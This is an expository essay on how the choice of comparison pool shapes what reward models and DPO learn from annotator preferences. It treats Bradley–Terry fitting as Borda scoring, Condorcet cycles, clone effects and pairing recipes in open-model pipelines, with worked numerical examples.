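# How the choice of comparison baseline changes what pairwise preference training treats as optimal

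## Pairwise preferences, comparison pools and two worked examples

Preference training methods adjust a language model after its initial training on text. The data come from annotators, who read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these comparisons because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can specify what makes it good. When annotators disagree, training has to settle whose preferences prevail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how many people's preferences combine into one decision.

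A pairwise judgment is relative. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the answer an annotator picks has to be better than the alternative but need not be correct. A model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. A response's score therefore depends on which responses it is compared with. This would matter little if all annotators ranked the responses the same way, because the top response would beat any other. When annotators disagree, changing the comparison set can change which response scores highest, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

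### From a comparison to a trained model

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on stored facts about them, 87 participants judged answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. They saw responses A and B side by side and marked their preference on a five-step scale, which offered a strong or a slight preference for either response and a tie in the middle. Some early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-step scale, which has no middle option and so rules out ties. According to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to "A won" or "B won" before training. The annotator can also be another language model, which costs less than a cent per judgment, compared with a dollar or more for a human.

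A language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, then draws one. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, calls this rule for choosing responses a policy. Training changes the policy, which is written π, with π(y) as the probability of response y. The notation omits the prompt because everything below concerns one prompt at a time.

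Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a new policy from comparisons. The version Lambert calls canonical comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI presented in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a text-completion model on example questions and answers until it answers questions reliably. They then collect comparisons (InstructGPT's covered about 33,000 prompts) and use them to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output one number, r(y), for a response y. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

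To get from wins and losses to numbers, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly always this is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The left side is the probability that y wins against y′. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Adding ten to every reward changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Fitting means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the rejected response has the higher reward, and it adjusts the model to reduce the sum over all pairs.

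The last stage then looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of π's responses) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses and the new policy moves to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. The penalty strength τ sets how heavily such a move is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained to maximise its score without the penalty will find responses that score well but read badly.

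No opponent appears in that objective. The opponents came in a stage earlier, with the pairs that annotators compared.

### Preference probabilities and Example 1

Halpern and colleagues define the preference probability, P(y ≻ y′), as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′, or equivalently the share of the whole annotator population who prefer y. A tie counts as half a vote for each response, so P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, and a response scores 0.5 against itself. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a particular formula for these probabilities, but they are defined even if that formula is wrong.

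The report's first running example comes from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025). Five annotators rank the colours red, green and blue, which stand for three possible responses to a prompt.

**Example 1: rankings**

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | R | G | B |
| 3 | B | R | G |

Counting heads pair by pair gives the preference probabilities. Each cell is the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

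**Example 1: preference probabilities**

| | against R | against G | against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| G | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

B beats both R and G by three votes to two, and all five annotators prefer R to G. A majority therefore prefers B to each alternative, but two annotators rank B last, and none rank R last.

No set of three rewards reproduces this table under Bradley–Terry. B beats R and G by the same margin, so R and G would need equal rewards, which would imply an even split between them, but the actual split is five to zero. The fitted rewards are therefore a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the idealised case, the compromise follows the Borda score (defined below), as the next section proves.

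### Opponent pools and win rates

The opponent pool, written μ, is the probability distribution over responses from which the opponents come. It can be a single response, a fixed collection, or the output of a model. The win rate of a response is its average preference probability over the pool:

P(y ≻ μ) = Σ μ(y′) · P(y ≻ y′), summed over all responses y′

For a policy, we average again, over the responses it produces. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define the preference between two policies this way, with a response drawn from each. The comparison pool can be unrelated to the reference policy in the KL penalty. Some methods use the starting model for both and others don't, and treating the two as the same thing causes much confusion.

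In Example 1, if the pool is half G and half B, R has the highest win rate, at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. B's win rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and G's is 0.45. If the pool is B alone, with the same five annotators, B has the highest win rate, at 0.5 against itself, while R and G each have 0.4.

The memory study's win rates are easy to misread without knowing the comparison pool. Each answer written with access to the user's stored memories was compared only with an answer by the same model without them. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the other in 41.9%, and called the rest about even. Counting ties as half-wins gives the answers with memories a win rate of 0.48. Calculated the same way, the rate is 0.56 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates don't show whether people liked Claude's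 answers more than Gemini's, because participants never compared one model's answers with the other's. The pairs were also atypical, because for each participant the study kept only the fifteen out of a hundred in which the stored memories made the largest difference.

### Example 2 and the Condorcet paradox

Example 1 has a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The second example has twenty annotators and three responses, none of which a majority prefers to both of the others.

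**Example 2: rankings**

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | X | Y | Z |
| 6 | Y | Z | X |
| 5 | Z | X | Y |
| 3 | X | Z | Y |

**Example 2: preference probabilities**

| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Of the twenty, 14 prefer X to Y, 12 prefer Y to Z, and 11 prefer Z to X. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each individual's ranking is consistent.

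The three majorities can form a cycle because they consist of different people. The six who rank X, Y, Z help X to beat Y and Y to beat Z, but they vote against Z when it is compared with X. Anyone with a consistent ranking can belong to at most two of the three majorities. Twenty people can therefore fill up to forty places, and three majorities of eleven need only thirty-three.

This is the Condorcet paradox. The smallest case needs three people, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Each colour beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so the votes give no reason to choose one colour over the rest. Example 2 has uneven margins, so different voting methods can pick different winners.

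Liu and colleagues prove that any cycle of more than three responses contains a cycle of three, so three responses are enough to study the problem. They also show that, if no pair is tied, a reward model can give the majority's choice the higher reward in every pair if and only if there is no cycle. In Example 2, the cycle makes this impossible because X would need a higher reward than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

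Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6% of mixes are cyclic if every mix of the six possible rankings of three responses is equally likely. The probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, provided at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from a distribution that does not favour some responses too heavily. Real annotators share tastes and respond to real differences in quality, so neither result predicts how often cycles occur in a given dataset. The results do show that cycles can occur even when every annotator is rational.

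### Cycles from noise and cycles inside one judge

Cycles in preference data can also arise without disagreement, for example from random error. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces one of eight equally likely patterns, two of which are cycles, so pure guessing yields a cycle a quarter of the time. People don't choose at random, but their judgments are only moderately consistent. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

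A single judge can also have circular preferences while consistently applying a rule. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) cite the mathematician Kenneth May's 1954 observation that this can happen when someone compares options on three features and prefers whichever is better on two. This is the Condorcet paradox with features in place of voters. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C on accuracy, C, A, B on clarity, and B, C, A on brevity. Then A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

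In practice this seems to be uncommon among people. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites analyses of many datasets in which violations of transitivity (the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) were relatively scarce. Such violations are also hard to measure. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, objected to the brain-imaging study named in their title, which sorted its participants by a descriptive index of intransitivity, and reclassified them with two explicit models of variable choice. One of these models lets a person's ranking change from one occasion to the next, as long as each ranking is transitive. A single annotator whose ranking varied in the proportions of Example 2 would, over many separate occasions, generate the same preference table as the twenty annotators,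 so telling the two cases apart requires knowing who gave which label.

The evidence on cyclic preferences in language models acting as judges is mixed. On long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six smaller models judge school texts and student essays, asked about every pair in both orders, and found strict cycles in 0.0% of triples for every model. The method probably explains part of the gap, because Brocai and Becker treat a verdict that flips with the order as a tie, so an undecided judge cannot produce a strict cycle. Most of the remaining inconsistencies came from indecision, where a judge could not separate A from B, or B from C, yet did prefer A to C, or the reverse. I would not call that a cyclic preference.

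Random error shrinks with more labels per pair, so deleting the cycles it causes does no harm. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a filter that cleans AI-generated preference data on this principle. It assumes that cycles come mainly from measurement error, and concedes that the filter may discard valid preferences where that assumption fails. More labels do not reduce disagreement between annotators. Twenty thousand annotators in the proportions of Example 2 would still split 70 to 30, 60 to 40 and 55 to 45.

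Persistent disagreement of this kind is common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside cases with only ties and slight preferences, it found annotators on opposite sides in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers then read a small sample of the disputed pairs, fifty from each dataset, to identify the causes. Length was a cause in roughly four cases in ten, and formatting and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Errors in a response were a cause in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The readers agreed only moderately on these causes. Because each comparison covers only two responses, the data can show that people differ but not that their differences form a cycle.

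In both running examples the annotators are the entire population and never waver. Every number in the tables reflects disagreement and nothing else.

### Best against whom?

With the tables in hand, one can ask which response does best against each possible single opponent.

| Example | Opponent | Best response | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | B | 0.6 |
| 1 | G | R | 1 |
| 1 | B | B | 0.5 |
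| 2 | X | Z | 0.55 |
| 2 | Y | X | 0.7 |
| 2 | Z | Y | 0.6 |

In Example 1, B is the best reply to every opponent except G. In Example 2, every response is the best reply to some opponent but also loses to some opponent, so "the response people prefer" has no meaning until we specify the alternative.

Social choice theory has several ways of filling the gap, and four recur in preference training. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a response drawn from the opponent pool. The Copeland score of a response is the number or share of other responses in the pool that it beats by majority. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by majority in pairwise comparisons, as B does in Example 1. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. It is also the equilibrium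 strategy when two policies compete to be preferred to each other.

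## Reward models and the Borda score

The rewards fitted to Example 1 can only be a compromise between the annotators' preferences. If developers draw both responses in every pair independently from an opponent pool μ, the fitted rewards rank the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores against μ.

### The proof

The proof rests on two idealisations. The comparisons are unlimited, so the data contain the exact preference probability for each pair. The reward model is also unrestricted, so the number it gives one response places no limits on the numbers it gives the others. Each comparison arises by drawing y from μ, drawing y′ from μ without regard to y, and asking a random annotator to choose. Averaged over such comparisons, the training loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) is, up to a constant factor,

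L(r) = − Σ μ(y) · μ(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)), summed over all y and y′

At the minimum of L, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and r(y) appears in two terms for each opponent z:

- where y wins, the derivative is −μ(y) · μ(z) · P(y ≻ z) · [1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))]
- where y loses, it is μ(y) · μ(z) · [1 − P(y ≻ z)] · σ(r(y) − r(z))

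Most of this cancels in the sum, which leaves

∂L/∂r(y) = μ(y) · Σ μ(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)], summed over all z

The case z = y can stay in the sum because its bracket is 0.5 − 0.5. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by μ(y) gives

Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) · P(y ≻ z)

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y against the same pool. Let f(t) = Σ μ(z) · σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. The equation becomes Borda(y) = f(r(y)), so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

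The result covers only responses that the pool can produce, since a response outside the pool never appears in the data. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, quote the mathematician L. R. Ford's condition for this, which is that for every split of the responses into two groups, some response in the second group has beaten some response in the first. A response that never loses breaks the condition, and its reward grows without limit. The usual remedy is a small penalty on the square of each reward. The ranking stays the same if the penalty on r(y) is weighted by μ(y), because f(t) then only gains a term proportional to t.

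Ernst Zermelo derived the central equation in the late 1920s, in work on rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace several later rediscoveries, all for data that followed the Bradley–Terry model, and credit Lowell Anderson and three co-authors with the general ranking result in 2009. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated that result for RLHF, with pairs drawn uniformly.

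### Right averages, wrong pairs

With a uniform pool in Example 1, the Borda scores are 0.633 for R, 0.567 for B and 0.3 for G. Solving the equations puts R's reward 0.31 above B's and B's 1.24 above G's. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Preference | Share of annotators | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R over G | 1 | 0.82 |
| B over G | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| R over B | 0.4 | 0.58 |

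The model mispredicts the win rate for every pair and reverses the majority between R and B, but each response's average win rate is exactly right. For example, R's predicted average is (0.5 + 0.82 + 0.58) / 3, or 0.633.

Such a fit almost always exists. Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, prove that essentially any set of average scores a tournament can produce matches the average scores of some Bradley–Terry model. The result follows from work by Harry Joe in 1988 that later probabilists seem not to have known. Of all the preference tables with the given averages, the Bradley–Terry table has the greatest entropy, which roughly means it keeps the individual splits as even as the averages allow.

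Fitting to averages discards any information about cycles. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards depend only on how many comparisons each response wins in total. Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing three results that form a cycle leaves every competitor with the same number of wins. In Example 2, X beats Y by 14 votes to 6, Y beats Z by 12 to 8, and Z beats X by 11 to 9. If two of the winner's votes in each contest go to the loser instead, X beats Y by 12 to 8, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z by 11 to 9. The first population has a Condorcet cycle and the second has X as its Condorcet winner, but when every pair appears equally often, both give the same rewards, with X first, Z second and Y last.

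Small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Suppose the reference policy gives R, G and B equal probability. With the fitted rewards above and τ = 1, R gets 51% of the probability and B gets 38%. With τ = 0.1, R gets about 95%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) that, as the penalty approaches zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest Borda score, however small its lead.

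### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, because developers usually merge everyone's labels. Others are the date, if preferences change with the season, and the instructions the annotator was following. Random error also fits the definition if one treats each lapse as an unrecorded influence on the choice. Since hidden context is nearly always present, training has to combine judgments made under different conditions, and by the theorem it does so according to the Borda score.

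The main example is a college-admissions chatbot. A company asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are from high-income families and would rather read something else. The answer without the grant information then gets the higher reward. For the other 20%, that information may decide whether they can afford college, but a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how much is at stake for them.

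More generally, a response's Borda score under a uniform pool is the average, over annotators, of its percentile in each annotator's own ranking. A move from the 60th percentile to the 70th counts the same whether the annotator barely notices the difference or their education depends on it. An experiment tested this on artificial data, with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable made the utility either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Average utility therefore kept rising past 0.8, while the Borda score fell from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

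The two measures rank responses the same way in some cases, for instance when hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data, which weakens the objection to Borda in particular. A rule that did respond to the intensity of preferences, however, would give more power to whoever had the most extreme ones.

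The same researchers looked for hidden context in a real dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't show which criterion the annotator used. The researchers gave their reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output, and counted how often the harmful response scored higher.

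| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures, as it should if it averages over the two instructions, but the experiment did not check whether its rewards follow the Borda order. As a remedy, the researchers trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response, so that disagreement between the two instructions produces a wide range. In one version, judging each response by the low end of its range cut the figure for harmful answers to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

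### How G decides between R and B

In Example 1, let r, g and b be the shares of R, G and B in the pool, which add up to 1. Counting a self-comparison as 0.5, the Borda scores are

- R: 0.5r + g + 0.4b
- G: 0.5g + 0.4b
- B: 0.6r + 0.6g + 0.5b

Subtracting B's score from R's gives −0.1r + 0.4g − 0.1b. Since r + b = 1 − g, this equals 0.5g − 0.1. R therefore has the higher reward if G makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and B has it if G makes up less. A uniform pool has g = 1/3, so R has the higher reward there.

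G can never win. R's score exceeds G's by 0.5r + 0.5g, which is positive unless the pool contains only B, and in that case B wins. But G's share of the pool determines whether R or B wins, because R beats G by five votes to none, while B beats it by only three to two.

Leaving self-comparisons out of the Borda score, instead of counting them as 0.5, can change which response ranks first, even though pairs of identical responses have no effect on training. In a pool of 80% R, 10% G and 10% B, averaging over only the other responses gives R a win rate of 0.7 and B a win rate of 0.6. The correct Borda scores are 0.54 for R and 0.59 for B, and the fitted model also ranks B first.

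Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the example as a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the choice between two options should not depend on a third. If R and B are the only responses, B wins three votes to two. Adding G makes R the winner, even though nobody has changed their preference between R and B.

Borda can be defended here because the comparisons with G are weak evidence that the minority cares more about this choice than the majority does. The two annotators who prefer R to B rank G between them, while the other three rank nothing between B and R. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, since it tends to pick a compromise over a response that a narrow majority loves and others reject. They also report the standard complaint that bland responses do well under such a rule. The defence supports giving G some weight,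 but it offers no reason to prefer a weight of 1/3 to one of 1/6, and a weight of 1/6 would reverse the result. In a training set, that weight may just reflect how often a language model wrote something like G.

Annotators can exploit G too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda voting can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose the pool is uniform and the three annotators who favour B falsely say that they prefer G, their least favourite response, to R. R's Borda score drops from 0.633 to 0.433, B's stays at 0.567, and G's rises only to 0.5, so the three get their first choice, B.

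### Clones and the weighted loss

Sampling from a language model often gives many answers that make the same points with different wording or length. In voting theory, such near-duplicates are called clones. Their number depends more on the model than on anyone's preferences. Under a uniform pool, adding clones changes g, and in Example 1 this changes the winner.

| Responses in a uniform pool | g | R's score | B's score | Winner |
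|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, G, B | 1/3 | 0.633 | 0.567 | R |
| R, G, four copies of B | 1/6 | 0.517 | 0.533 | B |
| Four copies of R, G, B | 1/6 | 0.567 | 0.583 | B |
| R, four copies of G, B | 2/3 | 0.817 | 0.583 | R |

Extra copies of either B or R help B. Copies of R help B because they also make comparisons with G a smaller share of the total, and R leads because of those comparisons. A developer who added paraphrases of R to make it more prominent would therefore make it lose.

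Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turn the problem into a formal requirement. They represent each response as a point in space, usually through an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that similar texts lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently close to an existing one changes the existing rewards arbitrarily little, and the new response gets nearly the same reward as its neighbour. They prove that standard reward fitting does not meet this requirement, even when the data give every preference probability exactly.

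Their solution gives each response y a weight w(y), the share of the response space that lies closer to y than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each pair's term by both responses' weights. In one of their illustrations, the space is a square with responses at three corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third corner changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. If annotators judge nearby responses similarly, this weighting is enough to make the method robust.

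To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions that stressed romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added clones to the data, those that stressed art came first. The weighted loss gave roughly the same average rewards with and without the clones. The researchers chose this case to show the problem clearly and do not claim that it shows how common harmful clones are in practice.

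The weighted loss has the same form as L, with w in place of μ, so the resulting model ranks responses by their Borda score against a pool in which each response y has weight w(y). This pool depends on the geometry of the response space, which someone has to choose, instead of on how responses were sampled. Suppose the response space is a line from 0 to 1. If an embedding places R, G and B at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, each has a weight of 1/3 and R ranks first. If another places them at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, G is the nearest response only between 0.45 and 0.6, so its weight is 0.15, and B ranks first.

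Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on developers' choice of embedding, distance measure and boundaries of the space. For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube in the embedding space and got similar results with other choices. Much of such a cube probably corresponds to no text anyone would write, so a uniform spread over it is hard to justify as a neutral pool. The method's advantage is that developers choose the weights openly and can check how much the rewards change under a different choice.

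### When the pool does not matter

The difference between two responses' Borda scores is the average, over the pool, of how much better one does than the other against each opponent. If y does at least as well as y′ against every opponent, y′ cannot score higher with any pool. If each does better than the other against some opponent, their order depends on the pool. In Example 1, R does better than B against G, but B does better than R against both R and B, so the pool determines which scores higher. R does at least as well as G against every opponent, so G cannot score higher than R with any pool.

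Such reversals cannot happen if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each preference probability then equals σ(r*(y) − r*(z)) for some true rewards r*, so a response with a higher r* does better against every opponent. The fitted rewards also no longer depend on the pool, because setting r = r* makes the bracket for each pair in the derivative zero, whatever the pair's weight.

For this to identify the rewards, the comparisons must form a connected network, in which a chain of compared pairs links any response to any other. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, call this a standard assumption. Without it, one could add ten to every reward in one part of the network without changing any prediction, so the data would not determine how responses in different parts rank against each other. Makur and Singh also provide a statistical test of whether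 a set of comparisons fits the model. They show that even a small deviation from the model, of order 1/√n for n items, can make a ranking based on the Bradley–Terry assumption differ from the Borda ranking. This does not conflict with the theorem, because their analysis uses spectral estimates of the scores rather than minimising L.

Clones can distort a ranking even when the statistical model is correct, if the data are limited. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies websites such as Arena, which rank language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. At the time of the study, the top model on Arena beat the twentieth in only 58% of comparisons, and a typical pair of models had tens to hundreds of votes. With such small margins and so few votes, chance affects the ranking. A company that submits the same model twice gets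 two scores that differ by chance, and can advertise the higher one. This advantage disappears as votes accumulate, but the clone effect in Example 1 remains however many votes there are.

### Correlated pairs and restricted reward models

The proof assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. If the choice of one affects the choice of the other, each response is compared with its own set of opponents. The function f then differs from response to response, and the last step of the proof fails. The only result that still holds is that each response's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate against the opponents it was paired with.

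In Example 1, the choice of pairs can change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose half of the comparisons are between R and B, the other half are between G and B, and R is never compared with G. B then makes up half of the responses in the data, and R and G make up a quarter each. If developers drew pairs independently from a pool with those shares, g would be 0.25 and R would have the highest reward. With the actual pairs, the model can match both preference probabilities exactly by placing B's reward 0.41 above each of the others. B then has the highest reward, and R ties with G even though all five annotators prefer R to G. If the only pairs were R with G and G with B, R would have the highest reward even though no annotator had compared it with B. Annotators always prefer R to G, so R's reward would rise until a penalty stopped it.

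Predicting what a reward model will favour therefore requires knowing both which responses are in the dataset and how the developers paired them. Many data recipes choose these pairs deliberately. How much utility annotators can lose as a result depends on the guarantees of each target. The labels also matter, because the theorem requires each comparison to reflect individual annotators' choices. Replacing these with a majority vote leads to the Copeland score.

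The second idealisation, an unrestricted reward model, never holds exactly. A real reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so changing one score changes others. This sharing is necessary because a typical response appears in only one comparison, and the model must extrapolate from similar responses. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that shared parameters can violate even unanimity, the requirement that a response everyone prefers should get the higher reward. An unrestricted model fitted to independently drawn pairs satisfies unanimity whenever the loss has a minimum, because its ranking is then the Borda ranking.

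A version of Example 1 shows why. Suppose the reward is a multiple of a response's length, and that R, G and B have 100, 200 and 500 words. The model can only choose whether to reward length or penalise it, and how strongly. The unanimous preference for R over G favours a penalty, but those two differ by just 100 words. B is much longer than both and beats each by three votes to two. With all three pairs equally common, the slope of the loss at zero shows which side prevails. Each pair counts by its margin above one half times the difference in length, in hundreds of words:

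- B over R: 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 in favour of length
- B over G: 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 in favour of length
- R over G: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 against length

The total is 0.2 in favour, so the fitted model rewards length and ranks G above R, against the wishes of all five annotators.

Real reward models have far more than one feature. The cleanest proofs concern linear models with fixed features, and Halpern and colleagues cite later work that extends the result to richer model classes. These results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. The Borda ranking is a reasonable first approximation for a flexible model trained on independently drawn pairs. It becomes less reliable as the pairing departs further from independence or the model has to extrapolate more.

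## Where training pipelines get their comparison responses

Technical reports on open models describe in some detail which responses developers compare. A response is on-policy if the model in training has just written it, and off-policy if it comes from another model or an earlier version. Many open pipelines use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy π directly, without a separate reward model. DPO minimizes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r(y) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Reward models are fitted with the same loss, so the choice of comparison responses affects DPO in the same way as it affects reward fitting.

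### Mixtures of models

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for drawing responses from many models. It used 63,967 instructions and 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Pythia-12B. For each instruction, four models picked at random each wrote one response. GPT-4 then read all four together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four responses make six pairs, so the dataset could have held about 384,000 pairs. It holds 340,025, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

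The opponent pool for an instruction is close to an equal mixture of the models:

μ(y) = (1/17) · Σ π_m(y), summed over the 17 models m

The match is not exact, because a response is never compared with another from its own model. Kinds of response can also have unequal shares of the pool even when models have equal shares. Ten of the 17 models are versions or descendants of Meta's Llama, so a habit they share can appear in more than half of the pool. Cui and colleagues included strong and weak members of the same family so that a family's style would not indicate a response's quality.

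Later recipes keep fewer pairs. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired the response that GPT-4o scored highest with one that scored lower (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2025). For some of the training data for the institute's Olmo 3 models, developers paired the best response with the worst (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

When annotators disagree, this filter changes the recorded preferences as well as the pool. Suppose each of the twenty annotators in Example 2 ranks X, Y and Z, and the developer keeps only the comparison between each annotator's first and last choices.

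| Pair | All preferences | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X wins 14 to 6 | Y wins 6 to 3 |
| Y and Z | Y wins 12 to 8 | Z wins 5 to 0 |
| Z and X | Z wins 11 to 9 | X wins 6 to 0 |

The filter reverses all three majorities. It keeps a preference for X over Y only if the annotator ranks Z between them, and just three of the fourteen do. The fitted rewards still put X first, Z second and Y last. With more responses, that ranking can change too. A compromise that everyone ranks second out of four would never appear in the data, even if a single judge with perfectly stable scores did all the labelling.

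### A strong model against a weak one

Geng and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, delta learning, which needs no judge. It labels a larger model's response as chosen and the response of a smaller model from the same family as rejected. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter (8B) version of Tülu 3 that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks before preference training. Training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o agreed with the labels in 80.5% of these pairs.

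Olmo 3's developers used the same method with a much wider gap between the two models, pairing preferred responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Both models wrote out their reasoning in the data for Olmo 3 Think and answered directly in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Training a development version of Think to imitate the 32B responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same version to prefer the 32B responses to the 0.6B responses raised the score to 72.9.

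No single μ describes such data, because the strong model's responses face only the weak model's, and vice versa. A short calculation shows what they teach. Let π_s be the strong model and π_w the weak one, each writing independently. For any two responses y and y′, the data contain "y chosen, y′ rejected" in proportion to π_s(y) · π_w(y′), and the reverse in proportion to π_s(y′) · π_w(y). The share of these pairs in which y is the chosen response is therefore

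π_s(y)π_w(y′) / [π_s(y)π_w(y′) + π_s(y′)π_w(y)] = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r(y) = log(π_s(y)/π_w(y))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, with unlimited data, a response's reward depends on how many times likelier the strong model is to write it than the weak model. Annotators' preferences don't affect the reward.

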